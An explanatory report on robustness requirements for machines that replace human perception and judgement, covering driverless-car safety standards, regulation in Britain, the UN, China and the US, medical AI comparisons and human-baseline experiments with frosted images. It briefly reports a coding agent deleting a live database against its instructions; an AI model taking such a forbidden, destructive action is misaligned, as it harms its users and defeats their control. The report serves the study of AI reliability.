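# Robustness requirements for machines that replace human perception and judgement

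## What does it mean for a machine to replace human perception or judgement?

A machine replaces human perception or judgement when it takes in images, sound or text and supplies the identification, decision or action that would otherwise have to come from a person. Automated taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Medical software reads scans and flags or names a disease. Speech recognition turns consultations and meetings into text. Phone apps describe a room, a label or a street crossing to blind users. In office work, AI agents look things up, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps. These agents are programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of text.

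All of these machines work in places that nobody arranged for them. A car's camera has to work with whatever is in the street, whereas a barcode scanner only reads barcodes printed for it. A robustness requirement limits how far a machine's performance may fall when conditions differ from those its makers expected.

Suppose a car's software must find every pedestrian in the images from its forward camera. Frost on the lens makes an image streaky and dim, but a person looking at it can still see a woman at the kerb. Frost, glare, dirt and worn parts are ordinary variation. Altering a road sign to fool the car is an attack, and defence against attacks is a separate subject with its own methods.

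### Assisting and replacing

The frosted camera might sound a warning to a driver who is watching the road herself, or it might feed a computer that steers and brakes. If the camera misses the woman at the kerb, the driver will probably see her anyway, but the computer won't detect her.

Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in a hundred and the driver notices nine in ten of those. One in a thousand then gets past both. Take the driver away, and the software must become ten times better just to leave the street as safe as it was. (If driver and camera tend to miss the same people, such as a figure in dark clothes at dusk, the driver adds less than this sum suggests.)

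SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, divides the scale between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving and must constantly supervise, even with her feet off the pedals. From Level 3, she is not driving while the automation is on, even if she is in the driver's seat, though at Level 3 she must take over when the car alerts her to do so.

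SAE International defines these levels by the role the design gives each party, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The level therefore establishes who is responsible for catching an error, but not whether anyone will catch it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that lapses in monitoring are themselves a hazard: people who overestimate how intelligent the assistance is stop monitoring it, and growing automation can erode the skill they would need to step in.

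The distinction between supporting and replacing a driver is even less clear when a system must act faster than a person can. PAVE classifies automatic emergency braking as Level 0 driver support, but Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that such a system has to act without any human intervention because no human can react in time. The machine therefore replaces the driver for that brief period, even though it is classified as driver support.

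Medicine has a similar scale. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to the wording of procedure codes (revised in May 2026), divides software into three classes. Assistive software supplies data for a doctor to interpret. Augmentative software computes something new from the data, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software reaches a clinical interpretation by itself, and has three levels. At Level I, it makes a recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject. At Level II, it goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time. At Level III, it starts tests or treatment and continues until a doctor intervenes. The important step is from Level I to Level II, because an error can then reach the patient without a doctor's approval if nobody notices it in time.

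For office software, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes assistants that produce advice or text while a user stays in the decision loop from agents that use software tools to make changes themselves. A user in the loop has a chance to catch errors but may miss them. The paper cites a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Anyone who looked up the references could have found the problem. An agent may act without first producing a draft that a user could check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

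A product's name is a poor guide to whether it replaces human perception or judgement. An app described as assistive technology replaces sight when a blind user asks it whether the crossing light is green, because the user usually cannot check the answer by looking. A machine's transcript of a medical consultation replaces hearing for a colleague who reads it a month later and has to rely on it as written, but not for the doctor who was in the room and can correct it.

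### The basic terms

*Reliability* is how dependably a system does its job over a stated period and under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, defines it similarly, drawing on an international standard. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and a body of evidence. For the frosted camera, the definition of failure must specify whether the software fails if it loses the woman at the kerb in a single frame of video, or only if it loses her for a full second. The description of the conditions must specify whether they include frost. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while the system and its conditions remain materially unchanged, so a software update could invalidate last winter's records.

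Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) note in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that reliability has no single standard definition, but they find a larger difference in what people mean by performance. Laws, standards and customers determine what an ordinary technical system must deliver, but AI developers mostly measure success on a set of tasks, and no standard specifies which tasks or which measure to use.

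*Robustness* is how well a system's performance holds when conditions differ from those its makers built or tested it for. A camera system that works faultlessly on every dry day in Arizona and fails at the first frost is reliable under the conditions its makers stated, but not robust. A system that found 85% of pedestrians in clear weather and 84% in frost would be robust enough, but it would miss too many pedestrians to drive safely.

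The *operating conditions* are the places, weather, users and tasks for which the maker declares a system fit. Driving engineers call them the operational design domain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the SAE definition, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and whether certain traffic or road features are present. A maker can exclude the frosted lens by writing "no driving below freezing". But such descriptions are coarse. "Light frost" covers countless patterns of ice on glass, and the paper describes the combinations at the level of pixels as practically infinite. A grey picture of one million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256 to the power of 1,000,000 forms, a number with more than two million digits.

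An *open environment* is a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance, such as a city street or a clinic. Rueß and Burton define it as one where the designer cannot say what the system should do in every possible set of conditions. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes traffic as a long tail, with some situations that occur all the time, a large number of rare ones, and some that are new. Frost by itself is easy to list, but nobody lists frost combined with a low sun and a man carrying a mattress across the road.

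*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. For example, if they collected their pictures in summer, the data shifts when the first frost comes. Abrecht and colleagues also mention sensors that degrade with age, cameras of a different make and changes in fashion, so the data a system receives can drift away from its test data even if nobody changes the system.

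A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. For the camera, it might be ten thousand street pictures in which people have marked every pedestrian. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that benchmarks are valuable as proxies, because nobody can try a system on every possible input and a representative sample has to be used instead. If the sample contains no frosted pictures, the score doesn't directly measure how well the system handles frost. A system with a high score may also do worse on new pictures for other reasons, such as test pictures leaking into the training data or backgrounds giving the answer away.

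A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same task. To get one for the frosted camera, researchers would show volunteers frosted pictures and count how many pedestrians they find. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses such experiments to estimate a human-tolerated range, which is how much an image can change without affecting people's ability to recognize what is in it. Frost is one of the changes it studies, and the frosted camera example is adapted from it, although its volunteers looked for cars.

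### The missing specification

Engineers use machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a model to fit examples, for pedestrian recognition because nobody has managed to write the task down as rules. A rule that requires an upright figure on two legs would miss a wheelchair user or a child crouching over a ball. A looser rule would count shop mannequins and people on advertising posters as pedestrians.

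Following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, Salay and colleagues suggest that there may be no specification for recognising a pedestrian. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and must be supplemented with examples. On this view, machine learning may be the only way to build the function. Hu and colleagues conclude that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot state clear requirements, yet then need clear requirements to show that the result is safe.

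For a brake controller, engineers can write down how much force must reach the wheels, and how soon, for a given pressure on the pedal, and a tester can check this with instruments. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then verify each stage of the design against its specification. For the pedestrian finder, they have a set of labelled pictures instead of a specification. Salay and colleagues object that such a training set is necessarily incomplete, that it may under-represent dangerous cases because these are rare, and that a model which fits the set is correct only with respect to the set.

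Rueß and Burton see a wider break with traditional safety engineering, which relied on a responsible human operator as the last resort, machines predictable enough to test, well-defined surroundings and a complete specification before operation began. A learned system that drives itself through a city undermines all four. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify.

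Perception tasks can still be partly specified. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard it is meant to prevent. Partial rules also help. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which a checking program could use to reject some false detections. But this rule is not enough to distinguish a person from the many other things under nine feet.

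Where rules can't define the right answer, testing still relies on human judgement, because people label the test pictures and their labels are treated as the right answers. Abrecht and colleagues call perfect labelling an elusive goal and warn that poor labels can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose a labeller sees nothing in a picture taken through a frosted lens, but a second camera with a clean lens shows a man standing there. If the label comes from the frosted picture, a system that misses the man is marked correct. If it comes from the clean one, the system is marked wrong, even though a person looking at the frosted picture would have missed him too. Looking at the pictures won't show which label is right, because that depends on whether the machine has to match human sight or avoid hitting people.

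### What average accuracy hides

Without a specification to test against, developers tend to rely on the share of test cases that a system gets right. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two systems can score equally on this kind of measure yet have entirely different faults, none of them obvious.

A hypothetical benchmark has 10,000 pictures with one pedestrian in each, and 400 of the pictures are frosted. System A finds every pedestrian in the clear pictures and half of those in the frosted ones. System B misses 2% of the pedestrians in both clear and frosted pictures, with no known pattern. Both systems miss 200 pedestrians and score 98%.

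| Pictures | System A finds | System B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (4% frosted) | 98% | 98% |
| Summer streets (none frosted) | 100% | 98% |
| Winter streets (20% frosted) | 90% | 98% |
| Frosted pictures only | 50% | 98% |

A's 98% is a fact about the benchmark's mixture of weather as much as about A. Its failures also come in runs, since a frosted lens stays frosted and picture after picture may fail for as long as the ice lasts. B's misses, if they were independent of each other, would hit the same pedestrian three pictures in a row only eight times in a million. (Successive pictures look alike, so the true figure would be higher.)

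On the other hand, an engineer who breaks the results down by weather will find A's fault at once and can heat the lens or keep the car parked on frosty mornings, which makes A the better system. B's errors are not tied to a condition that the engineer could fix or avoid in this way. NIST mentions that measuring accuracy can include separate results for different segments of the data, and this advice is easy to follow. However, it works only for conditions that somebody thought to label, and labels will never cover every condition in an open environment.

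Rabanser and colleagues make the same complaint about measuring office agents by accuracy, which does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They also argue that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if the unpredictable ones happen less often. That seems right when someone can use that predictability to exclude the bad conditions or check the doubtful cases. When no one can, the system that fails less often is better, because predictability alone does not protect a pedestrian from being hit.

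The average also gives every error the same weight. Abrecht and colleagues note that mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, and that objects near the car usually matter more than distant ones. If A's 200 misses were all people on a far pavement and B's were all people in the lane ahead, the two scores would still be equal. For office work, Rabanser and colleagues contrast a formatting mistake with a deleted file.

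Finally, an accuracy score doesn't measure whether the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. For example, the camera software might detect that ice is obscuring its view and slow the car or ask a person to take over. Formal measures of this ability exist, and Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a generative AI system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a human reviewer. An accuracy score that counts answers only as right or wrong would normally record this as an error.

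## Should the machine match an average person, a careful one, or do better?

A requirement that software detect pedestrians in frost needs a pass mark, but the task itself doesn't determine whether that should be 95% or 99.9%. Engineers and lawmakers usually base the mark on human performance and require the machine to do at least as well as the person it replaces. But a driving examiner drives more safely than someone texting at the wheel, so someone has to choose which human the machine must match, or how much better it must be. This debate is most developed for driverless cars, because governments have had to write an answer into law.

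### Four candidate standards

In a hypothetical country, 100 drivers all cover the same distance. Ninety of them are careful and crash once every million miles. The other ten drink, text or speed, and crash eleven times every million miles. The average is then two crashes per million miles, so a machine that only matched the average would crash twice as often as a careful driver.

| Standard for the machine | Crashes allowed per million miles |
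|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | 2 |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | 1 |
| A fixed multiple, here five times as safe as the average | 0.4 |
| A net reduction in harm | Depends on whose driving it replaces |

Suppose that a driverless car crashes 1.5 times per million miles, which is less often than the average driver. The average is an attractive standard because ordinary crash statistics supply it, and because a car that beats it will prevent crashes if it takes over a typical share of the country's driving. Yet this car drives worse than ninety of the hundred people it might replace, because the ten reckless drivers cause more than half of all crashes and raise the average crash rate.

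The same car fails the standard of the careful and competent driver. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (British Department for Transport, 2026) describes this standard as the legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely. The argument for applying it to machines is equal treatment, since the law already holds human drivers to it. But courts use it to judge conduct, such as whether a careful driver would have overtaken on a particular bend, rather than to set a crash rate per million miles. Crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from careless ones, so the figure of 1 in the table is an assumption and would be hard to measure.

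Requiring machines to be a fixed number of times safer than people leaves a margin for measurement errors and reflects the hope that machines, which don't drink or get tired, can do much better than people. But a multiple of five is no easier to justify than three or ten. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that the required level of safety should be higher than the level in recent crash data for the same area and service, because the European Union wants safer roads.

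Requiring a net reduction in harm directly addresses what most people want from the technology, which is fewer deaths and injuries. It is also the hardest standard to apply in advance, because the effect depends on what the car replaces. The car prevents 9.5 crashes per million miles if it takes over from the ten reckless drivers, but adds half a crash over the same distance if it takes over from the careful ones. It also adds road journeys if people use it instead of trains.

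### The argument over early release

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, makes the best-known case for a low bar. It compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would spread or improve, so the study estimated road deaths under each policy in hundreds of possible futures. In the long run, the 10% policy saved more lives in every future the study explored, and in many of them it saved over half a million more.

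Little of that saving comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 370 of those deaths. Most of the saving comes later, because makers use what they learn from cars on the road to improve them, and safer cars then spread sooner than they would under a stricter policy.

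The argument therefore depends on how much the makers learn from public driving that they could not learn with a trained person at the wheel. If supervised testing teaches them nearly as much, waiting does less harm. The argument also depends on public patience, because a few shocking crashes in the first year might delay the technology by more than a strict standard would. Finally, it requires a regulator to be able to tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous, which takes an enormous amount of driving if the measure is deaths.

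Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that driverless cars should lower total harm but argues that this is not enough. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a good average can hide two things that society does not accept from human drivers.

A good overall safety record should not excuse negligent driving. A woman who drives through a red light and hits a cyclist cannot defend herself by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and a company whose car does the same should not be able to point to its fleet's statistics. A fall in total deaths can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but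 ten more pedestrians would die each year, though pedestrians gain nothing from the new seats and airbags and never agreed to the exchange.

A defender of early release can answer that delay has victims too, even though nobody can name them. This is a serious objection to keeping cars off the road until they never make a careless mistake. It is less persuasive against Koopman's position, because a regulator can admit cars that are modestly safer than the average driver and still hold the maker liable for each negligent act, require it to correct the fault and check that no group is worse off. The two sides conflict only when a fleet that is safer overall still has a known fault. Taking the cars off the road would then lead to more deaths on average, while leaving them there means knowingly accepting more crashes of that kind. A software fault is also present in every car that runs the software,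 whereas a bad habit belongs to one driver, which is a reason to be stricter with the company than with an individual driver.

### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the four standards. The government must frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads are safer than they would have been without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June, contains the draft Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will have to take into account when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The draft sets the minimum level at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Under its ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

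1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users;
2. keep control at all times, including during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
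8. detect emergency services and respond safely to their instructions;
9. drive itself only within the limits for which its makers designed it;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The sixth principle answers part of Koopman's objection, although "disproportionate" allows some increase and the draft gives no figure. Under the tenth, anyone who compares the vehicle with human drivers should use data from comparable places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. This would exclude the ten reckless drivers in the imaginary country of 100.

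In their 2022 joint review of the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission gave the government three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about what the standard should be, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government later proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

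The department now gives several reasons for going no higher. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and when the department asked what driving at that level would look like, many of the behaviours people named also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. The UN's rules use the careful and competent driver as well, so a stricter British bar would place extra demands on manufacturers, slow down authorisation and postpone the safety benefits. (One respondent also feared that an excessively cautious car would provoke aggressive driving in the people behind it.)

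The lack of a definition is a weaker reason than it looks, because the same exercise produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. But courts and driving examiners have applied that standard to people for decades, which counts in its favour. The point about delay is the RAND argument again, this time used to defend a middle position. It is stronger here than it was for the 10% policy, because a car that really matches careful drivers is already much better than the average driver.

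The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for practical reasons. British trials are too small to show with statistical confidence that a vehicle has met such a target. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable, so it is hard to get a fair local figure for human drivers. Above all, collision figures are available only after the cars have been driving for some time, but a minister has to decide whether to allow them before they start.

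The draft therefore describes behaviour that an examiner can observe before authorisation. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact standard for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

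This reasoning works well for people. A learner who watches for children between parked cars during her test will probably do so on other streets, because she applies the same understanding there. A machine might handle every hazard in the test and then fail when frost and a low sun occur together, so passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will drive elsewhere. Respondents also wanted cars to be able to detect their own faults, which no human driver has to demonstrate. The draft covers this only indirectly, through the principle about limits. The Act provides a second check by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet's actual safety and publish a report each year. The department finds one American operator's crash record somewhat encouraging, but warns that other companies' cars may perform differently.

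Industry largely supports the draft. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a summary of the trade association's response, endorses both the level and the use of behaviours, but asks for more guidance on how officials will apply them. PAVE UK asks signatories of its draft charter for organisations involved in self-driving to support the principle that the vehicles should at least match careful and competent drivers and eventually surpass them. The consultation has closed and the department is analysing the responses. The statement will take effect only if Parliament approves the final version.

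### The UN, China and the United States

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An earlier report, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), gives the central principle that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Both conditions matter because a car could match careful drivers in its total number of crashes and still carry an unreasonable risk of a particular failure, such as not noticing wheelchairs.

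The vote did not bring the rules into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that this was expected to take about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Countries in a different treaty, including the United States, have a parallel text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, states that each of these countries is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

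The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on pass or fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, monitoring in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the session report containing this explanation.

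The human standard is similarly loose. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver "a general concept" and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. A manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a reference driver, show that the system behaves as a careful driver would, or do both, and the guidance would treat neither approach as better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different evidence, and much will depend on how hard each national authority questions them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated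 Driving Systems Adopted* its advocacy director describes them as the beginning of a framework, not proof that the technology works.

China announced mandatory standards on 4 August 2026. They take effect on 1 July 2027 and cover robotaxis and cars that need a person ready to take over, according to *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Manufacturers must ensure their systems can match the safety of human drivers, tell buyers about the systems' limits, and, in cars with a backup driver, monitor whether that person is ready. In AFP's summary, "human drivers" could mean average drivers or careful ones. In the imaginary country, that choice alone would double or halve the number of crashes allowed.

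The United States has not chosen a human standard for driverless cars. Its regulator plans to identify and test "behavioral competencies", the things an automated car must be able to do. The July 2026 planning document, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and for measures that predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency.

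Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Jonathan Morrison, who heads the regulator, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. This is nearly the opposite of the UN's approach. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need rules they can test against without asking an official for an opinion. However, a fixed list of tests covers only the situations on it, and an open environment will always contain others. A safety case can cover a wider range of situations, but it leaves more to the reader's judgement.

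Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Sidley doubts it, since no rule has been proposed yet. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, reports only that work on performance requirements has begun. The notice also describes an older comparison that already applies to some driverless cars. A maker that wants to sell a vehicle that does not meet every federal standard, perhaps because it has no brake pedal, can seek an exemption on the ground that it is at least as safe overall as ordinary vehicles. This test compares vehicles and does not involve a model driver.

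### What the public asks for

Early surveys found that people wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones, so the researchers could find the risk levels at which the two were equally acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of the current level.

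Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in *How safe is safe enough?*, which reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. They point to a general distrust of decisions made by algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. A car that is safer than the average driver does not appeal to someone who thinks she is much safer than average too. She may be right. In the imaginary country, ninety drivers out of a hundred have fewer crashes than the average, because the reckless ten raise it. But no more than half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, and many more than half tend to think they are.

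Both surveys asked people for a quick reaction to a technology that few had seen. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) gave 84 people more time. Researchers held six workshops, with separate groups of drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, in Stirling and around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed what a careful driver would do in various situations. They completed a survey before and after.

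Beforehand, 38% of those surveyed considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45% were unsure. Afterwards, 73% considered it reasonable. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to people and machines rose from 55% to 89%. Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a bar.

These figures come from a small group that was not a representative sample. Support rose because the researchers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, as a "golden standard". The researchers suggest that the graph may have won more support than the words alone would have done. Without it, interpretations varied widely. One participant thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the top 5%. The legal standard matches neither figure,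 because it is a minimum that every driver must meet on every journey, however many actually do. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than ministers will apply.

Participants in the discussions also thought about safety in terms of conduct. They talked about anticipating hazards, leaving space and showing consideration, and seldom mentioned casualty rates until somebody raised them. When the researchers described a crash, participants rarely excused the driver and assumed that a careful driver would have avoided it. Their attitude is closer to Koopman's than to RAND's. Some disagreed, including a non-driver in Leicester who thought automated cars deserved the leniency that people receive after a single accident.

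Participants cared as much about who checks the car as about how well it must drive. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Governments have spent years on the choice of human standard, but it reassured these people less than an examination by someone with no financial interest in the car. No participant wanted companies to set the standard or assess themselves.

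### Clinicians as the standard in medicine

In medicine the human standard is usually a panel of clinicians. Researchers give the same scans to the software and to several doctors, then compare both sets of answers with a reference, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of senior specialists. They report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. If the software does as well as the doctors on both, the researchers typically describe it as performing at the level of clinicians.

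Nagendran and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 studies comparing software with clinicians in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. The abstracts of 61 studies claimed that the software was at least comparable to clinicians. The median number of experts in the comparison group was four, and only nine studies collected their cases prospectively, meaning after the study had begun. The review is several years old, but it shows that "clinician level" can mean the performance of only a few experts. Four specialists at one teaching hospital do not represent the average doctor or the careful one, and a different four might have set a different standard.

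The comparison also takes away much of the information clinicians normally use. A radiologist at work can look at last year's scan, read why the patient came in and call the referring doctor. If she has to judge an isolated image in a study, she may do worse than usual, which would make the software look better by comparison. Sensitivity and specificity also measure only the accuracy of the diagnosis, not what happens to the patient afterwards. Software that finds more small tumours than doctors do might save lives, or it might lead to operations on tumours that would never have caused harm, and its agreement with a reference answer doesn't show which.

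The panel also does not represent what would happen to the patient without the machine. Suppose that 100 people in a rural district have an eye disease, that only 40 of them can get an appointment with a specialist, and that the specialist detects the disease in 90% of those she sees. She finds 36 cases. Software that detects only 80% of cases would find 80 if it screened everybody. In a city where all 100 already see a specialist, replacing her with the same software would mean missing ten more people. A requirement to match the specialist would keep the software out of both places, while a requirement to reduce harm could allow it in the rural district, provided that someone there can treat the patients it finds and deal with its false alarms.

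## How can a requirement be written for an ability that nobody can fully define?

A law can require a car to drive as well as a careful and competent driver, but an engineer has to turn that into something a computer can check. Engineers have no complete definition of perception to check the software against. Instead, they have tried measuring what people can still recognise in a degraded picture, and listing the situations in which the machine has to work.

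### A rule borrowed from human sight

Hu and colleagues' rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. For example, if people still see a car after frost is added to a clear photograph of one, the software should still identify a car. Hu and colleagues do not try to define a car. The rule covers only part of what good perception involves, but a program can test that part.

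Some of the same researchers had tried the idea on a smaller scale in a position paper, Hu, Salay and colleagues' *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They took a street scene and added noise that, according to a formula for visibility, was too faint for people to see. YOLO v4, a program that finds and labels objects in pictures, then mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original. Because nothing visible had changed, people can tell that something is wrong without having to define a traffic light.

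Requirements are easier to write for changes people cannot see than for visible ones such as frost. Enough frost will stop anyone from recognizing what they are looking at, so a requirement about frost has to state how much the software must tolerate.

### Measuring how much a picture has changed

The strength setting in a program that adds frost to photographs is a poor measure of how much it degrades them, because the same setting can ruin one photograph and barely affect another. Similarly, brightening a dark picture makes the objects in it easier to see, but brightening a pale one washes them out. Adding up the differences between pixels doesn't work well either, because the total doesn't match how much change people notice.

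Hu and colleagues therefore built a measure called *visual change*, written Δv, from two existing formulas for image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether a person could see the change at all, and is infinite if she could not. Visual information fidelity (VIF) compares the altered picture with the original. It equals 1 for perfect quality, falls towards 0 as the picture gets worse, and rises above 1 if the change has improved it. Visual change is then:

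- Δv = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the picture
- Δv = 1 − VIF, in all other cases

A frosted picture with a VIF of 0.3 has a visual change of 0.7. The formulas only rank pictures from barely changed to unrecognisable. The limit on that scale depends on what people can see, so finding it takes an experiment.

### Keeping answers correct and keeping them the same

Hu and colleagues use this limit to state two requirements. *Correctness-preservation* requires the software to be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals, for all changes within the range that humans tolerate. A tester needs labelled pictures to check this.

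*Prediction-preservation* means that the software must keep giving the same answer, right or wrong, when a picture is altered. Even tiny changes flip a few answers, so the target is not 100%. The software must keep at least as large a share of its answers across the whole range of changes as it keeps under the slightest ones. A maker can run this check on unlabelled pictures.

The paper illustrates both requirements with three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, got one of the three originals and two of the six copies right. Both shares are a third, so it met the correctness requirement. It kept its answer for all three mildly altered copies but for only five of the six overall, so it failed the prediction requirement.

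A classifier that is wrong two times out of three can therefore meet the correctness requirement, so a maker also needs a requirement for clear pictures. A changed answer can also be an improvement. YOLO v4 found the car only after the researchers added noise, and prediction-preservation would count that change against it.

### Finding the human-tolerated range

To decide which changes mattered, the researchers went through CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. They kept the 954 entries that image changes could represent and looked for software that imitates them. The experiment used eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

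About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then had to choose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 80,000 answers, half of them about originals.

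The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this was at a visual change of 0.84. A similar test for the share of answers that stayed the same gave a limit of 0.91 for frost.

| Frosted picture | VIF | Visual change | Must the software stay as accurate? | Must it keep its answers? |
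|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frost | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy frost | 0.12 | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Near-total frost | 0.05 | 0.95 | No | No |

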